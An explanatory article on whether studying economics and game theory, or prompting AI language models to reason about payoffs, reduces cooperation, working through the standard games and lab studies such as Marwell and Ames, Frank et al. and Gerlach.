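# Does training in rational choice theory make people and AI agents less cooperative?

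## The question and the games used to study it

In *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, Marwell and Ames (1981) reported that first-semester economics graduate students gave 20% of their tokens to a common pot that paid out to everyone in their group. High school students who faced almost the same choice gave 42%.

Researchers have argued ever since about whether economics teaching makes people less cooperative or economics attracts people who were already less cooperative. They mainly suspect rational choice theory, the theory that agents choose what best satisfies consistent preferences given their beliefs, and game theory, which applies it to situations where each person's result depends on what others do. The question is whether learning these theories changes how people act when private gain conflicts with the common good. More recently, researchers have asked whether prompting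 or training AI language models to reason about payoffs makes them cooperate less.

Much of the evidence comes from simple games that people play for money or points. Several are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. In this literature, cooperating means choosing the action that helps the group but earns the player less, and defecting means choosing the one that earns the player more.

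### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players and two moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name: a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, and each does better by confessing whatever the other does, though both would do better if both kept silent. With points in place of prison terms, the game looks like this (the row player's points come first):

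| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more points in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. A player who wants as many points as possible does not need to guess what the other will do. But if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

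The argument depends only on the order of the four numbers. Defecting alone (5) must earn more than mutual cooperation (3), which must earn more than mutual defection (1), which must earn more than cooperating alone (0). The size of the differences may still matter to real players. If mutual cooperation earned 4.9 points, defecting on a cooperator would gain only a tenth of a point, and a player might well not bother.

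The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these values in a well-known tournament of computer strategies, which Heller has replicated in code. The strategies played a repeated game, in which the same partners play several times and a player who defects now may lose the partner's cooperation later. The dominance argument given here is about the one-shot game, which a player plays only once with a partner.

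### The public goods game

Public goods games extend the dilemma to groups and let people cooperate by degrees. Each of *n* players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *m* and divides the result equally among all the players, including those who put nothing in. Each player therefore earns:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (*m*/*n*) × all contributions

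The game is a social dilemma when *m* is between 1 and *n*. Each point contributed then produces more than one point for the group, because *m* is greater than 1, but returns less than one point to the contributor, because *m* is less than *n*.

Suppose four players have 100 points each and the pot doubles, so that *m*/*n* is one half. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 400 to 800 and pays each player 200. If one player free-rides, which means taking a share of the common good without contributing to it, the pot grows from 300 to 600 and pays each player 150. The free-rider also keeps the original 100 and ends with 250. A player who contributes alone does worst, ending with 50, because the 100 points become 200 and are split four ways.

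| Players who contribute all 100 | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 200 | – | 800 |
| Three | 150 | 250 | 700 |
| Two | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| One | 50 | 150 | 500 |
| None | – | 100 | 400 |

A player who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 50 points, while the group as a whole loses 100, no matter how many others contribute. Free-riding is therefore the dominant strategy, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma, and a group of players who care only about their own points ends in the bottom row. Researchers usually report the average share of the endowment that people contribute. The 1981 figures of 20% and 42% are averages of this kind.

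### Ultimatum, dictator and trust games

Three other games recur in the studies, and all of them involve splitting or sending money. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) gives their standard rules and usual results.

- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Purely selfish players would settle on the smallest possible offer, but many responders reject lopsided splits, and responders on average come away with roughly 40%.
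- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing, while actual dictators typically give around 20%.
- In the trust game, the first player may send money to a second, the experimenter increases the amount on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. A selfish second player returns nothing, and a first player who expects this sends nothing.

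Experimenters often run these games once and keep the players anonymous. Someone who expects to meet a partner again may be generous to earn repayment or protect a reputation, and a one-shot anonymous game removes both motives. It also removes much of ordinary social life, as Fehr and Charness acknowledge, so its results are better evidence about motives than about how people treat their colleagues.

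### Rational choice is not the same as self-interest

The predictions of zero giving assume that people are rational and that they care only about their own material payoff. These assumptions are easy to confuse, but only the first is part of rational choice theory in its basic form. The self-interest model adds the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* (2003), an agent's preferences are rational if they are complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. A choice is rational if no available option ranks higher.

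The blog post *Rational != Self-interested* (2014) distinguishes rationality, which concerns the means people choose, from self-interest, which concerns their ends. Giving thousands of dollars to a carefully chosen charity can be rational without being self-interested. Day trading on bad tips until commission fees use up one's savings is self-interested but irrational.

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) explained how rationality came to be confused with selfishness. Some economists define a person's utility as a number that represents that person's own consistent choices. Under that definition, an egoist, an altruist and a political militant all "maximise their own utility" if their choices are consistent, even though the phrase sounds like a description of selfish people. The word "payoff" is ambiguous in the same way. In formal game theory, a payoff represents how a player evaluates an outcome,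 which may include feeling guilty as well as receiving money (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). Experimenters control the money but not the guilt, so a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in dollars may not be one for the people playing it.

Economists use the term social preferences for concern about other people's payoffs, fairness or returning kindness. In a simple model that Fehr and Charness review, a person weighs the other player's payoff against her own, and the weight depends on whether she is ahead or behind. A player might give both payoffs equal weight when she is ahead and ignore the other's payoff when she is behind. If she defects on a cooperator, she gets 5 and the other gets 0, which she values at 2.5, the average of the two. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her, so she would rather cooperate with a cooperator. She would rather defect against a defector,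 because defecting is then worth 1 to her and cooperating is worth 0. Defecting therefore does not dominate for her, even though her preferences are consistent and she always picks what she likes best.

Players like her are common. Fehr and Charness conclude from the evidence as a whole that a large majority of people have some sort of social preferences and only a minority are purely self-interested.

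But students often learn the two ideas together. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rational choice theory* (1998) describes the motives in rational choice explanations as usually self-interested, but sometimes much broader. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021) write in *Economics students* that the conventional economics taught at most universities and business schools models agents as purely self-interested. A student in such a course learns both a method for working out which action best serves a given aim and an assumption about what people's aims are. If the course changes behaviour, either could be responsible, and comparing people who took the course with people who did not cannot show which.

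### What a difference between students could mean

If economics students free-ride more than others, the difference may have existed before they studied economics (a selection effect), or the teaching may have caused it (a training effect, which much of the literature calls indoctrination). Girardi notes in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that a simple comparison between economics students and others cannot separate the two effects.

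The *Philosophy of Economics* entry cites Marwell and Ames's 1981 result as evidence that studying theories of self-interested people makes students more self-interested. But Marwell and Ames suggested that economists might be selected for their preoccupation with the rational allocation of money, or might start to behave as their theories describe. Their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

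Espín and colleagues use a common rule of thumb to separate selection from training. A difference between economics students and others in their first year suggests selection, and a wider gap among older students suggests training. The rule is weaker when the first-years and the older students are different people, because the older group may have been different from the start, or its more cooperative members may have dropped out. Selection and training can also both contribute to the gap.

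Training could affect cooperation in two ways. It might make students care less about other people's payoffs, or it might make them expect other people to behave selfishly. A change in expectations alone can be enough to make someone defect, as the player from the earlier calculation shows. Let *q* be the probability she assigns to the other player cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* to her and defecting is worth 2.5*q* + (1 − *q*), so cooperating is worth more to her only if *q* is above two thirds. She cooperates if she thinks that four in five people do, but defects if a lecturer convinces her that only half do, even though she is as generous as before.

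Some games separate preferences from expectations better than others. In a dictator game, the recipient cannot respond, so the dictator's beliefs about how the recipient will act should not affect the gift. In a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, or for the first player in a trust game, both preferences and expectations can matter, so a fall in cooperation does not by itself mean that players have become more selfish.

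Researchers can also ask about preferences and beliefs separately. Espín and colleagues surveyed about 600 students at the University of Granada in 2010. Economics and business students expressed less concern than other students about people with less money than themselves. This gap was present in the first year and showed no sign of growing. The survey also asked whether higher unemployment benefits make fewer people willing to work. The two groups did not differ in the first year, but among older students, those in economics and business agreed more often. Espín and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that less concerned students choose these subjects, while the training changes students' beliefs about others. They concede that answers to the question about benefits may instead reflect political views or a textbook account of the labour market. This is a serious reservation because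 the finding about beliefs rests on that one question. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues measured social preferences with experiments and separately elicited beliefs about other people's self-interest.

### Terms for the experiments on language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and follow written instructions. Researchers test one by describing a game in the prompt, the text they give the model, and recording its choice. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to work through steps before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps without that instruction. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples or rewards. It changes the model itself, whereas a prompt changes only the model's input.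 Comparing a fine-tuned copy of a model with an unaltered copy rules out a selection effect, because the two were identical before the fine-tuning. A selection effect remains possible when researchers compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, because the two may differ in much more than whether they write out steps.

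## What the theory recommends and how learning it could change behaviour

Game theory's advice to a self-interested player depends on the game. Defecting is the dominant choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be the best choice when the same players meet repeatedly. A course that only taught students to apply the theory correctly should therefore lower their cooperation in one-shot games, but could leave it unchanged or even raise it in repeated ones.

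### Games that may always continue

Game theorists write the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma as *T* for defecting on a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. In the example used so far, these are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the players continue to another round with probability *p* after each one, so no round is certain to be the last. A regular at a local restaurant is in a game with a high *p*, and a passing tourist is in one with a low *p*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers think this explains why people tip better close to home.

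Suppose also that the other player uses a strategy known as grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting in every later round. A player who always cooperates with this partner earns *R* each time, for an expected total of

*R* + *pR* + *p*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *p*)

A player who defects earns *T* once. The partner then defects for good, so the most the player can earn in any later round is *P*, and the expected total is

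*T* + *pP* + *p*²*P* + … = *T* + *pP*/(1 − *p*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if *R*/(1 − *p*) ≥ *T* + *pP*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives *R* ≥ (1 − *p*)*T* + *pP*, which rearranges to

*p* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs in the example, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

| Probability of another round | Expected total from always cooperating | Expected total from defecting |
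|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

Defecting gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later round. When *p* is 0.5, the players can expect one more round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Defecting later does not help, because the same comparison applies in every round. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, since a player who expects the other to keep defecting does best by defecting too.

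A similar threat works in the four-player public goods game described earlier. If the others permanently stop contributing after anyone free-rides, a free-rider gains 50 points once and then loses 100 in each later round. A player can therefore expect to earn at least as much by contributing as by free-riding when *p* is at least one third.

The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best reply however high *p* is. Milder threats also deter less. Tit for tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournament, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Against tit for tat, a player can defect once, cooperate in the next round while the partner retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. This earns 5 and then 0, instead of 3 in each round, and gains the player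 nothing if *p* is at least two thirds.

### A known last round

Now suppose both players know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten they have no later cooperation to lose, so each defects, as in a one-shot game. In round nine both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens, so again they have no later cooperation to lose and each defects. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two self-interested players who follow it earn 10 points each, while two who cooperate throughout earn 30 each.

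People rarely play this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. It also describes informal experiments from around 1950 in which the mathematician Howard Raiffa found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" players acted as backward induction suggests.

One explanation is that players cannot follow the reasoning. Another is that the reasoning assumes too much. Each player must be certain that the other is rational and self-interested, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. They must remain certain even after a long run of cooperation that two such players should never have produced. They must also share knowledge of the exact number of rounds. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this shared knowledge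 is enough to make cooperation possible.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player can have the same effect. In their main model, one player, Column, thinks there is a small chance that her partner, Row, can play only tit for tat. Row is in fact self-interested and can play any strategy. If he defects just after Column has cooperated, she learns that he isn't limited to tit for tat. Backward induction then applies, and both players defect until the end. Early in a long game, Row's reputation is worth more to him over the remaining rounds than the gain from defecting once, so he imitates tit for tat. Column does well by cooperating with him, even if she strongly suspects that he is pretending.

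Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on how likely Column thinks it is that Row is a tit-for-tat player, but not on the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a one-in-ten chance that Row is such a player, their formula implies that Row is certain to play tit for tat while more than 62 rounds remain, which covers the first 938 rounds of a 1,000-round game. The limit is loose, as they point out, so cooperation may last longer. But the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a game of ten or twenty rounds, which is closer to the length most experimenters can run.

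In their second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys cooperating with a cooperator. Purely self-interested players can then cooperate until near the end, but only if each expects the other to do so. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and it appeared to predict people's behaviour well.

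A student who learns backward induction and believes that everyone is rational and selfish has a reason to defect from the first round of a repeated game with a known last round. Learning about reputation as well gives even a selfish student a reason to cooperate until late in the game. So when people or language models cooperate for most of a game and then defect in an announced last round, they may be acting out of careful self-interest.

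### Must a rational player defect in a one-shot dilemma?

Reputation cannot help in a game that players play only once, but some philosophers deny that a rational player must defect even then. The best-known argument is in Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1992, first published in 1986). Gauthier wanted to show that morality can be a rational constraint on the pursuit of self-interest. He contrasted people who always do what is best for themselves with "constrained maximisers", who keep a mutually beneficial agreement if they expect the other side to keep it, and otherwise look after themselves.

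Gauthier's argument depends on people being "translucent", meaning that others can often, though not always, tell what they intend. If people would break an agreement whenever they gained by it, others would refuse to make agreements with them. In a population of constrained maximisers who always recognise one another, a constrained maximiser earns 3 points per game. An opportunist who passes for trustworthy with probability *e* earns 5 when the deception works and 1 when it fails, or 1 + 4*e* on average. Being trustworthy therefore earns more points as long as *e* is below one half. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to have this disposition, and therefore rational to act on it even when breaking the agreement would bring a larger gain.

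The standard objection is to that last step. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that acquiring a disposition can be rational but argues that acting on it may still be irrational. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One makes threats to enslave the other, who can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it would be rational for the other to refuse and die, because the disposition was a good one to acquire.

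Gauthier replied that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit then supposed that a disposition to ignore threats had already saved the person's life once, so it had been worth acquiring even though it was now about to kill him. If Gauthier retreated further by requiring a disposition to be useful at the moment of acting, he could no longer defend trustworthiness, the case he cared about most. Trustworthiness is useful while people negotiate an agreement, but it may be a burden when the time comes to keep a promise they could secretly break.

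Parfit and Gauthier agree that self-interested people may do well to make themselves trustworthy, but they disagree about whether keeping a costly promise is then rational. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argued that the case for constrained maximisation may hold only for a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier later changed his argument. By 2013, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he described rational cooperators as people who look for an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection fails that test because mutual cooperation is better for both players.

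Computer programs can be more transparent than people, because one program can read another's code. The philosopher Peter Danielson built a program that approximates constrained maximisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it cooperates with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. But Danielson also built a program that cooperates only when its cooperation determines whether the other program cooperates. This second program did as well against its copies as the first did against its own, and it did better against unconditional cooperators because it exploited them.

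Gauthier's argument is weakest in anonymous one-shot experiments, because the players can learn nothing about each other's intentions. People who cooperate in these experiments may have social preferences, may have misunderstood the game, or may be following habits that serve them well elsewhere.

### How a course could lower cooperation

In *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues list three ways in which economics teaching might make students more selfish. It exposes them to a model of people as purely self-interested. It may give them "moral wiggle room" to act selfishly without feeling unfair. And it may lead them to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash with their behaviour. The games suggest other possibilities, and several could operate at once. To tell them apart, researchers would need more than one measure of cooperation,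 taken before and after the course, and a comparison group that did not take it.

A course might reduce cooperation simply by helping students understand the incentives. Some may cooperate beforehand because they have not noticed that defecting pays more. If so, a comprehension test should show that the fall in cooperation comes from students who understood the game only after the course. Their gifts in a dictator game should not change, because nobody needs a course to see that keeping the money pays more. They should also contribute more in a public goods game whose multiplier is larger than the number of players, because each point they contribute returns more than a point to them.

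Students might also come to expect other people to defect. To test this, researchers would need to ask them to predict what others will do, preferably paying them for accuracy, as some laboratory studies of economics students have done. The predictions should become more pessimistic, and cooperation should fall with them. Dictator gifts should again stay the same. A stricter test is to let students move second in a prisoner's dilemma, after seeing what their partner did. If only their expectations have changed, they will still cooperate with a partner who has cooperated.

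If students come to care less about others, their behaviour should change even when they don't have to predict what anyone else will do. They should give less in a dictator game, return less as the second player in a trust game, and defect more often on a partner who they know has cooperated. Lower giving in the dictator game alone would not prove that they care less, because students might have learned what experimenters expect of economists. Anonymous gifts to real charities would be better evidence, provided the students did not know they were being studied.

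A course could change what students think is acceptable without changing how much they care about other people. If lecturers treat selfishness as normal or sensible, students may come to believe that others will not disapprove of it. To test this, researchers would have to ask students which choices most people consider appropriate and, separately, what they expect most people to do. If students use economics as an excuse for selfishness, their behaviour should depend on whether an excuse is available. Researchers could test this with a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, by letting that player choose whether to find out how the decision affects the recipient. Students who want an excuse would give as much as they did before the course when they know the consequences, but would more often choose not to know.

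Students who have spent weeks solving games may treat any similar situation as a game to be won. Researchers could test this by describing the same payoffs in different ways, such as a business negotiation and a shared household bill. If so, students who took the course should differ from those who didn't mainly when the description resembles their coursework. Trying to win also differs from trying to earn as much as possible. If a player can choose either 3 points for each player or 2 points for herself and none for her partner, she will take the 3 points if she is self-interested and the 2 if she wants to beat her partner.

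### Can a theory of selfishness make itself true?

These routes concern individual students. In 2005 the organisational scholars Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton made a larger claim, that economic theories can produce the behaviour they assume. They restated and defended it in *How and Why Theories Matter* (2009), where they describe three mechanisms. People design institutions based on a theory, come to accept its assumptions as norms, and adopt its language, which affects the options they notice. For example, a manager who believes that employees are selfish might replace trust with monitoring and bonuses, giving employees less reason to do anything the bonuses don't reward.

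In *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, a critique that *Organization Science* published in 2009, Felin and Foss (2008) argue that objective reality and human nature limit how far a false theory can reshape behaviour. For example, economists long assumed that people know everything relevant to their choices, but this assumption did not make people omniscient. People also revise false beliefs as they gather evidence, so the effects of a false prophecy tend to be small and to fade. Felin and Foss suspect that economics is influential partly because self-interest is a real human motive. When economic language makes people less cooperative in experiments, Felin and Foss attribute the effect to short-term cues, and they deny that defecting in a laboratory game is unethical.

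Ferraro and colleagues conceded that a theory can become self-fulfilling only if people know it and can act on it, someone changes social arrangements to fit it, and its supporters have the power to make those changes. On this account, omniscience is a poor counterexample, because people cannot choose to be omniscient the way they can choose to be more selfish.

The two sides also disagree about the Black-Scholes model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. According to Ferraro and colleagues, market prices in Chicago at first differed widely from the formula's, but moved closer after traders received sheets and software based on it. Felin and Foss answer that traders adopted the formula because it captured the value of options better than the alternatives. Both accounts could be true, since a formula can be better than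 its rivals and still change the prices it describes. Ferraro and colleagues add that the formula's predictions became much less accurate after the stock market crash of 1987, which counts against the view that it had simply uncovered the true value of options.

Ferraro and colleagues say the question is empirical, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how the answer could depend on whom students meet. The player described earlier cooperates only if she thinks the other player is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. If everyone in a class is like her and a lecturer convinces them that only half of people cooperate, they will all defect. When they play each other, they will find even less cooperation than the lecturer predicted, so nothing they see in class will correct their belief. If they play with people from outside the class who still cooperate, they will see evidence against it, and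 the effect should fade, as Felin and Foss expect.

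## Laboratory games comparing economics students with others

Most of the evidence that economics students cooperate less comes from experiments in which they and other people play the same game. These comparisons can show whether a gap exists and roughly how large it is. Some researchers have also used them to study whether economics students expect less of other people and whether the gap is already there when students start the subject.

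### Contributions to a common pot

Marwell and Ames ran twelve public goods experiments by telephone and post, and only the last one involved economics students. The players in the basic version were 32 high school students in Madison, Wisconsin. Marwell and Ames told each student that the group had eighty members, and gave the student 225 tokens to divide between two "exchanges". A token in the individual exchange earned its owner one cent. A token in the group exchange earned the group about 2.2 cents, which all eighty members shared equally, so the owner got less than a thirtieth of a cent.

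If all eighty students kept their tokens, each would earn $2.25. If they all put everything into the group exchange, each would earn $4.95. A student who kept everything while the other 79 contributed would earn $6.65. An experimenter went through the instructions with each student by telephone until the student understood them. The student then had a day or two to decide.

Marwell and Ames tested the claim that people will voluntarily contribute practically nothing to a public good. They asked a panel of specialists what theory predicted for their game, and five of the six who made predictions said players would contribute nothing or less than 5% of their tokens. The high school students contributed far more, 42%. Marwell and Ames then varied the rules and the players.

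| Version of the game | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Basic version, high school students | 42% |
| Some players have more tokens or a larger share of the pot | 53% |
| The pot pays almost nothing unless contributions pass a threshold | 51% |
| The same threshold, in groups of four | 60% |
| Players have played before, and payoffs are doubled | 47% |
| Payoffs are five times as high | 28–35% |
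| Players hear how much others gave and can then give more | 43–50% |
| The group must spend its earnings from the pot together | 84% |
| Economics graduate students, and payoffs are doubled | 20% |

(The 60% leaves out players who had so large a stake in the pot that they could profit by filling it alone. They gave 87%.)

People usually gave between 40% and 60%. The difference between the economics students and those in the basic version was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

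The result is poor evidence about the effects of teaching, because the 32 economics students were in their first semester of graduate school and their courses had had little time to change them. When Marwell and Ames asked them later, only two could name the theory behind the experiment. The students may have studied economics as undergraduates, but Marwell and Ames do not report how much.

The economists' tokens were also worth twice as much as those in the basic version. Higher stakes may make people less generous, since contributions fell when Marwell and Ames multiplied the payoffs by five. But even then the high school students gave more than the economists did, and the students gave 47% of their tokens when the payoffs were doubled. The students in the doubled version had played before, so the comparison is imperfect, but the value of the tokens is unlikely to explain why the economists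 gave only 20%.

Marwell and Ames also asked participants what a fair contribution would be. More than three quarters of the non-economists said about half of the tokens or more. More than a third of the economists refused to answer or gave answers too complicated to classify, and the rest were much more likely than the other participants to say that giving little or nothing was fair. The economists were also about half as likely to report being concerned with fairness when they decided. They may have cared less about fairness, or they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

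The economics students may also have seen little point in contributing because they expected others to contribute little. The specialists on the panel predicted that people would contribute about 20% on average, which is what the economics students gave, and the students may have been as pessimistic. But Marwell and Ames found no systematic difference in expectations between participants who contributed a lot and those who did not.

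The comparison group in Marwell and Ames's 1981 study is a more serious problem. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, point out that half of the high school students and undergraduates were female, while men almost always outnumber women in groups of economics graduate students. Marwell and Ames did not report how many of their economists were men. In Frank and colleagues' own experiment, men defected considerably more often than women. Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, mentions that a later attempt to replicate the 1981 result failed.

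### Ultimatum games and prisoner's dilemmas

In 1991 the economists John Carter and Michael Irons avoided some of these problems by comparing economics majors with other undergraduates in an ultimatum game over $10. According to a longer version of Frank and colleagues' paper, the 43 economics majors proposed to keep $6.15 on average, and the 49 other students $5.44. As responders, the economics majors would accept as little as $1.70 on average, while the others wanted at least $2.44.

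Economics students were closer to the self-interest model in both roles, but only their behavior as proposers suggests that they were less generous. Accepting a low offer leaves both players with more money than rejecting it. The lower minimum that economics students would accept therefore shows that they were less willing to pay to punish an unfair split, which is different from being less willing to cooperate.

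Carter and Irons gave the role of proposer to the students who had scored higher in a word game. Frank and colleagues suggest that those students may have felt they had earned a larger share. Economics majors might be especially likely to think so, because they learn a theory in which workers' pay reflects what they produce. In that case, they could have cared about fairness as much as anyone and kept more because they had a different idea of what was fair.

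Frank and colleagues used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned $2 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned $3 and the cooperator earned nothing. Students first met in groups of three to get to know one another. Each student then went to a separate room and chose whether to cooperate or defect with each of the other two. Frank and colleagues added a random amount to each student's total pay so nobody could work out what the others had done. They explained the game beforehand and checked afterwards that the students had understood it.

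The students played 267 games. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. Frank and colleagues ran a regression on the 207 students who had treated both partners alike, controlling for sex, year of study and the version of the game. They estimated that economics majors were about 17 percentage points more likely to defect than comparable students in other subjects. The standard error was about 8 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 2 to 32 points. Men were 24 points more likely to defect than comparable women.

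The gap depended heavily on what the students could say to each other before they chose. In one version, they could promise to cooperate, though they knew nobody could enforce the promise or find out who had broken it. In the other two, they could talk for up to 10 or 30 minutes but could not make promises about the game.

| | Economics majors who defected | Other students who defected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
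| Promises allowed | 28.6% | 25.9% | 2.7 points |
| Promises not allowed | 71.8% | 47.3% | 24.5 points |

(The regression table in the web copy of the paper has two of the labels the wrong way round, which makes it look as if students defected most when they could make promises. The table in the journal agrees with the text.)

A student who cared only about money would have promised to cooperate and then defected. In the conversations that Frank and colleagues recorded, every student promised to cooperate, and when promises were allowed, economics majors cooperated in more than 70% of their choices. Most economics majors must therefore have cared about something besides their own pay. They may have disliked breaking their word, or they may have wanted to cooperate with a partner who would do the same and believed their partner's promise. Either way, a short conversation was enough to overcome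 whatever made economics majors defect more in the other two versions.

Frank and colleagues concentrate on the versions without promises because they think these are closer to most social dilemmas outside the laboratory. People rarely get the chance to promise one another in person not to litter a deserted beach, for example. But co-workers, neighbours and business partners often make promises to each other, and the experiment gives little reason to expect economics students to be less cooperative in those relationships.

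### Beliefs about others and concern for them

Economics majors might defect more because they expect their partners to defect. In the longer version of their paper, Frank and colleagues report that economists in their experiments were 42% more likely than others to predict that their partners would defect. To test whether this explained the whole gap, they gave a questionnaire to 31 students in an advanced public finance course, most of them economics majors, and to 41 Cornell undergraduates from other subjects. It asked what each student would do if they were certain of their partner's choice.

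| | Economics students who would defect | Other students who would defect |
|---|---|---|
| Partner will certainly cooperate | 58% (18 of 31) | 34% (14 of 41) |
| Partner will certainly defect | 97% (30 of 31) | 88% (36 of 41) |

Nearly all students said they would defect if they knew their partner would defect. Economics students and others differed mainly in what they would do if they knew their partner would cooperate. Pessimism about the partner cannot explain this difference, because the question stated what the partner would do.

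The answers also allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap would remain if both groups had the same beliefs about what their partners do. Suppose that students learn their partner's choice before making their own, that 80% of partners have cooperated, and that students do what they said they would. Economics students then defect 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 97% = 66% of the time. Other students defect 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 88% = 45% of the time, so the gap is 21 points. If half of the partners have cooperated, the figures are 77% and 61%, and the gap is 16 points.

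Now suppose students have to guess whether their partners will cooperate, and they weigh the two possibilities in the same way. If economics students think half of their partners will cooperate and other students think 80% will, economics students would defect 77% of the time and the others 45%, a gap of 32 points. Making the economics students as optimistic as the others would remove a little over a third of that gap. The beliefs in this example are invented, but it shows that expectations could matter a good deal and still leave most of the difference unexplained.

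The questionnaire was hypothetical, so students who had learned in class that defecting is the dominant strategy may have given it as the correct answer but would have acted differently with a real partner and real money. Most of the economics students were in their third or fourth year, so their answers cannot show whether they felt the same way when they started university.

Gerlach studied expectations in a game played by 165 undergraduates at a British university, 42 of them in economics and the rest in arts or science subjects. In the game, a proposer divides £12 with a receiver. A judge, who has £7, can leave the division alone or give up £2 to change it. A selfish judge never pays the £2, so a selfish proposer who expects to meet one offers nothing. Every student played all three roles, and Gerlach later picked seven groups of three at random and paid them according to their choices.

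He wanted to distinguish three explanations. Economics students might care less about fairness, have a different idea of what is fair, or expect others to behave unfairly.

| | Economics | Arts | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | £2.83 | £4.75 | £4.79 |
| Offer they expected to receive | £2.88 | £4.21 | £3.98 |
| Offer they considered fair | £5.06 | £5.27 | £5.32 |
| Mentioned fairness when explaining their offer | 48% | 67% | 59% |
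| Overruled an offer they considered unfair | 16% | 48% | 60% |

The groups had very similar ideas of what was fair. Economics students mentioned fairness less often. This difference was not statistically significant, but it could still be real because the study had only 42 economics students. Economics students clearly expected less from others and offered less themselves. Gerlach estimates that their lower expectations account for about 53% of the gap in offers.

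He explains this with a theory of social norms, on which people follow a rule of fairness if they think others accept it and keep to it. On this view, economics students accept the same rule as everyone else but feel less bound by it because they expect others to break it. If this is right, pessimism about others could reduce giving even in a dictator game, so smaller gifts there would not be clear evidence that students care less about others.

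Gerlach asked students what they expected before they chose their own offers, so that they would be less likely to adjust their expectations to fit their behaviour. He acknowledges that some may have settled on an offer as soon as they read the instructions and then assumed that others would do the same. Some proposers may also have made generous offers just to keep the judge from stepping in. One student offered £3 and explained that this was deliberately unfair, but probably not unfair enough for a judge to spend £2 on changing it.

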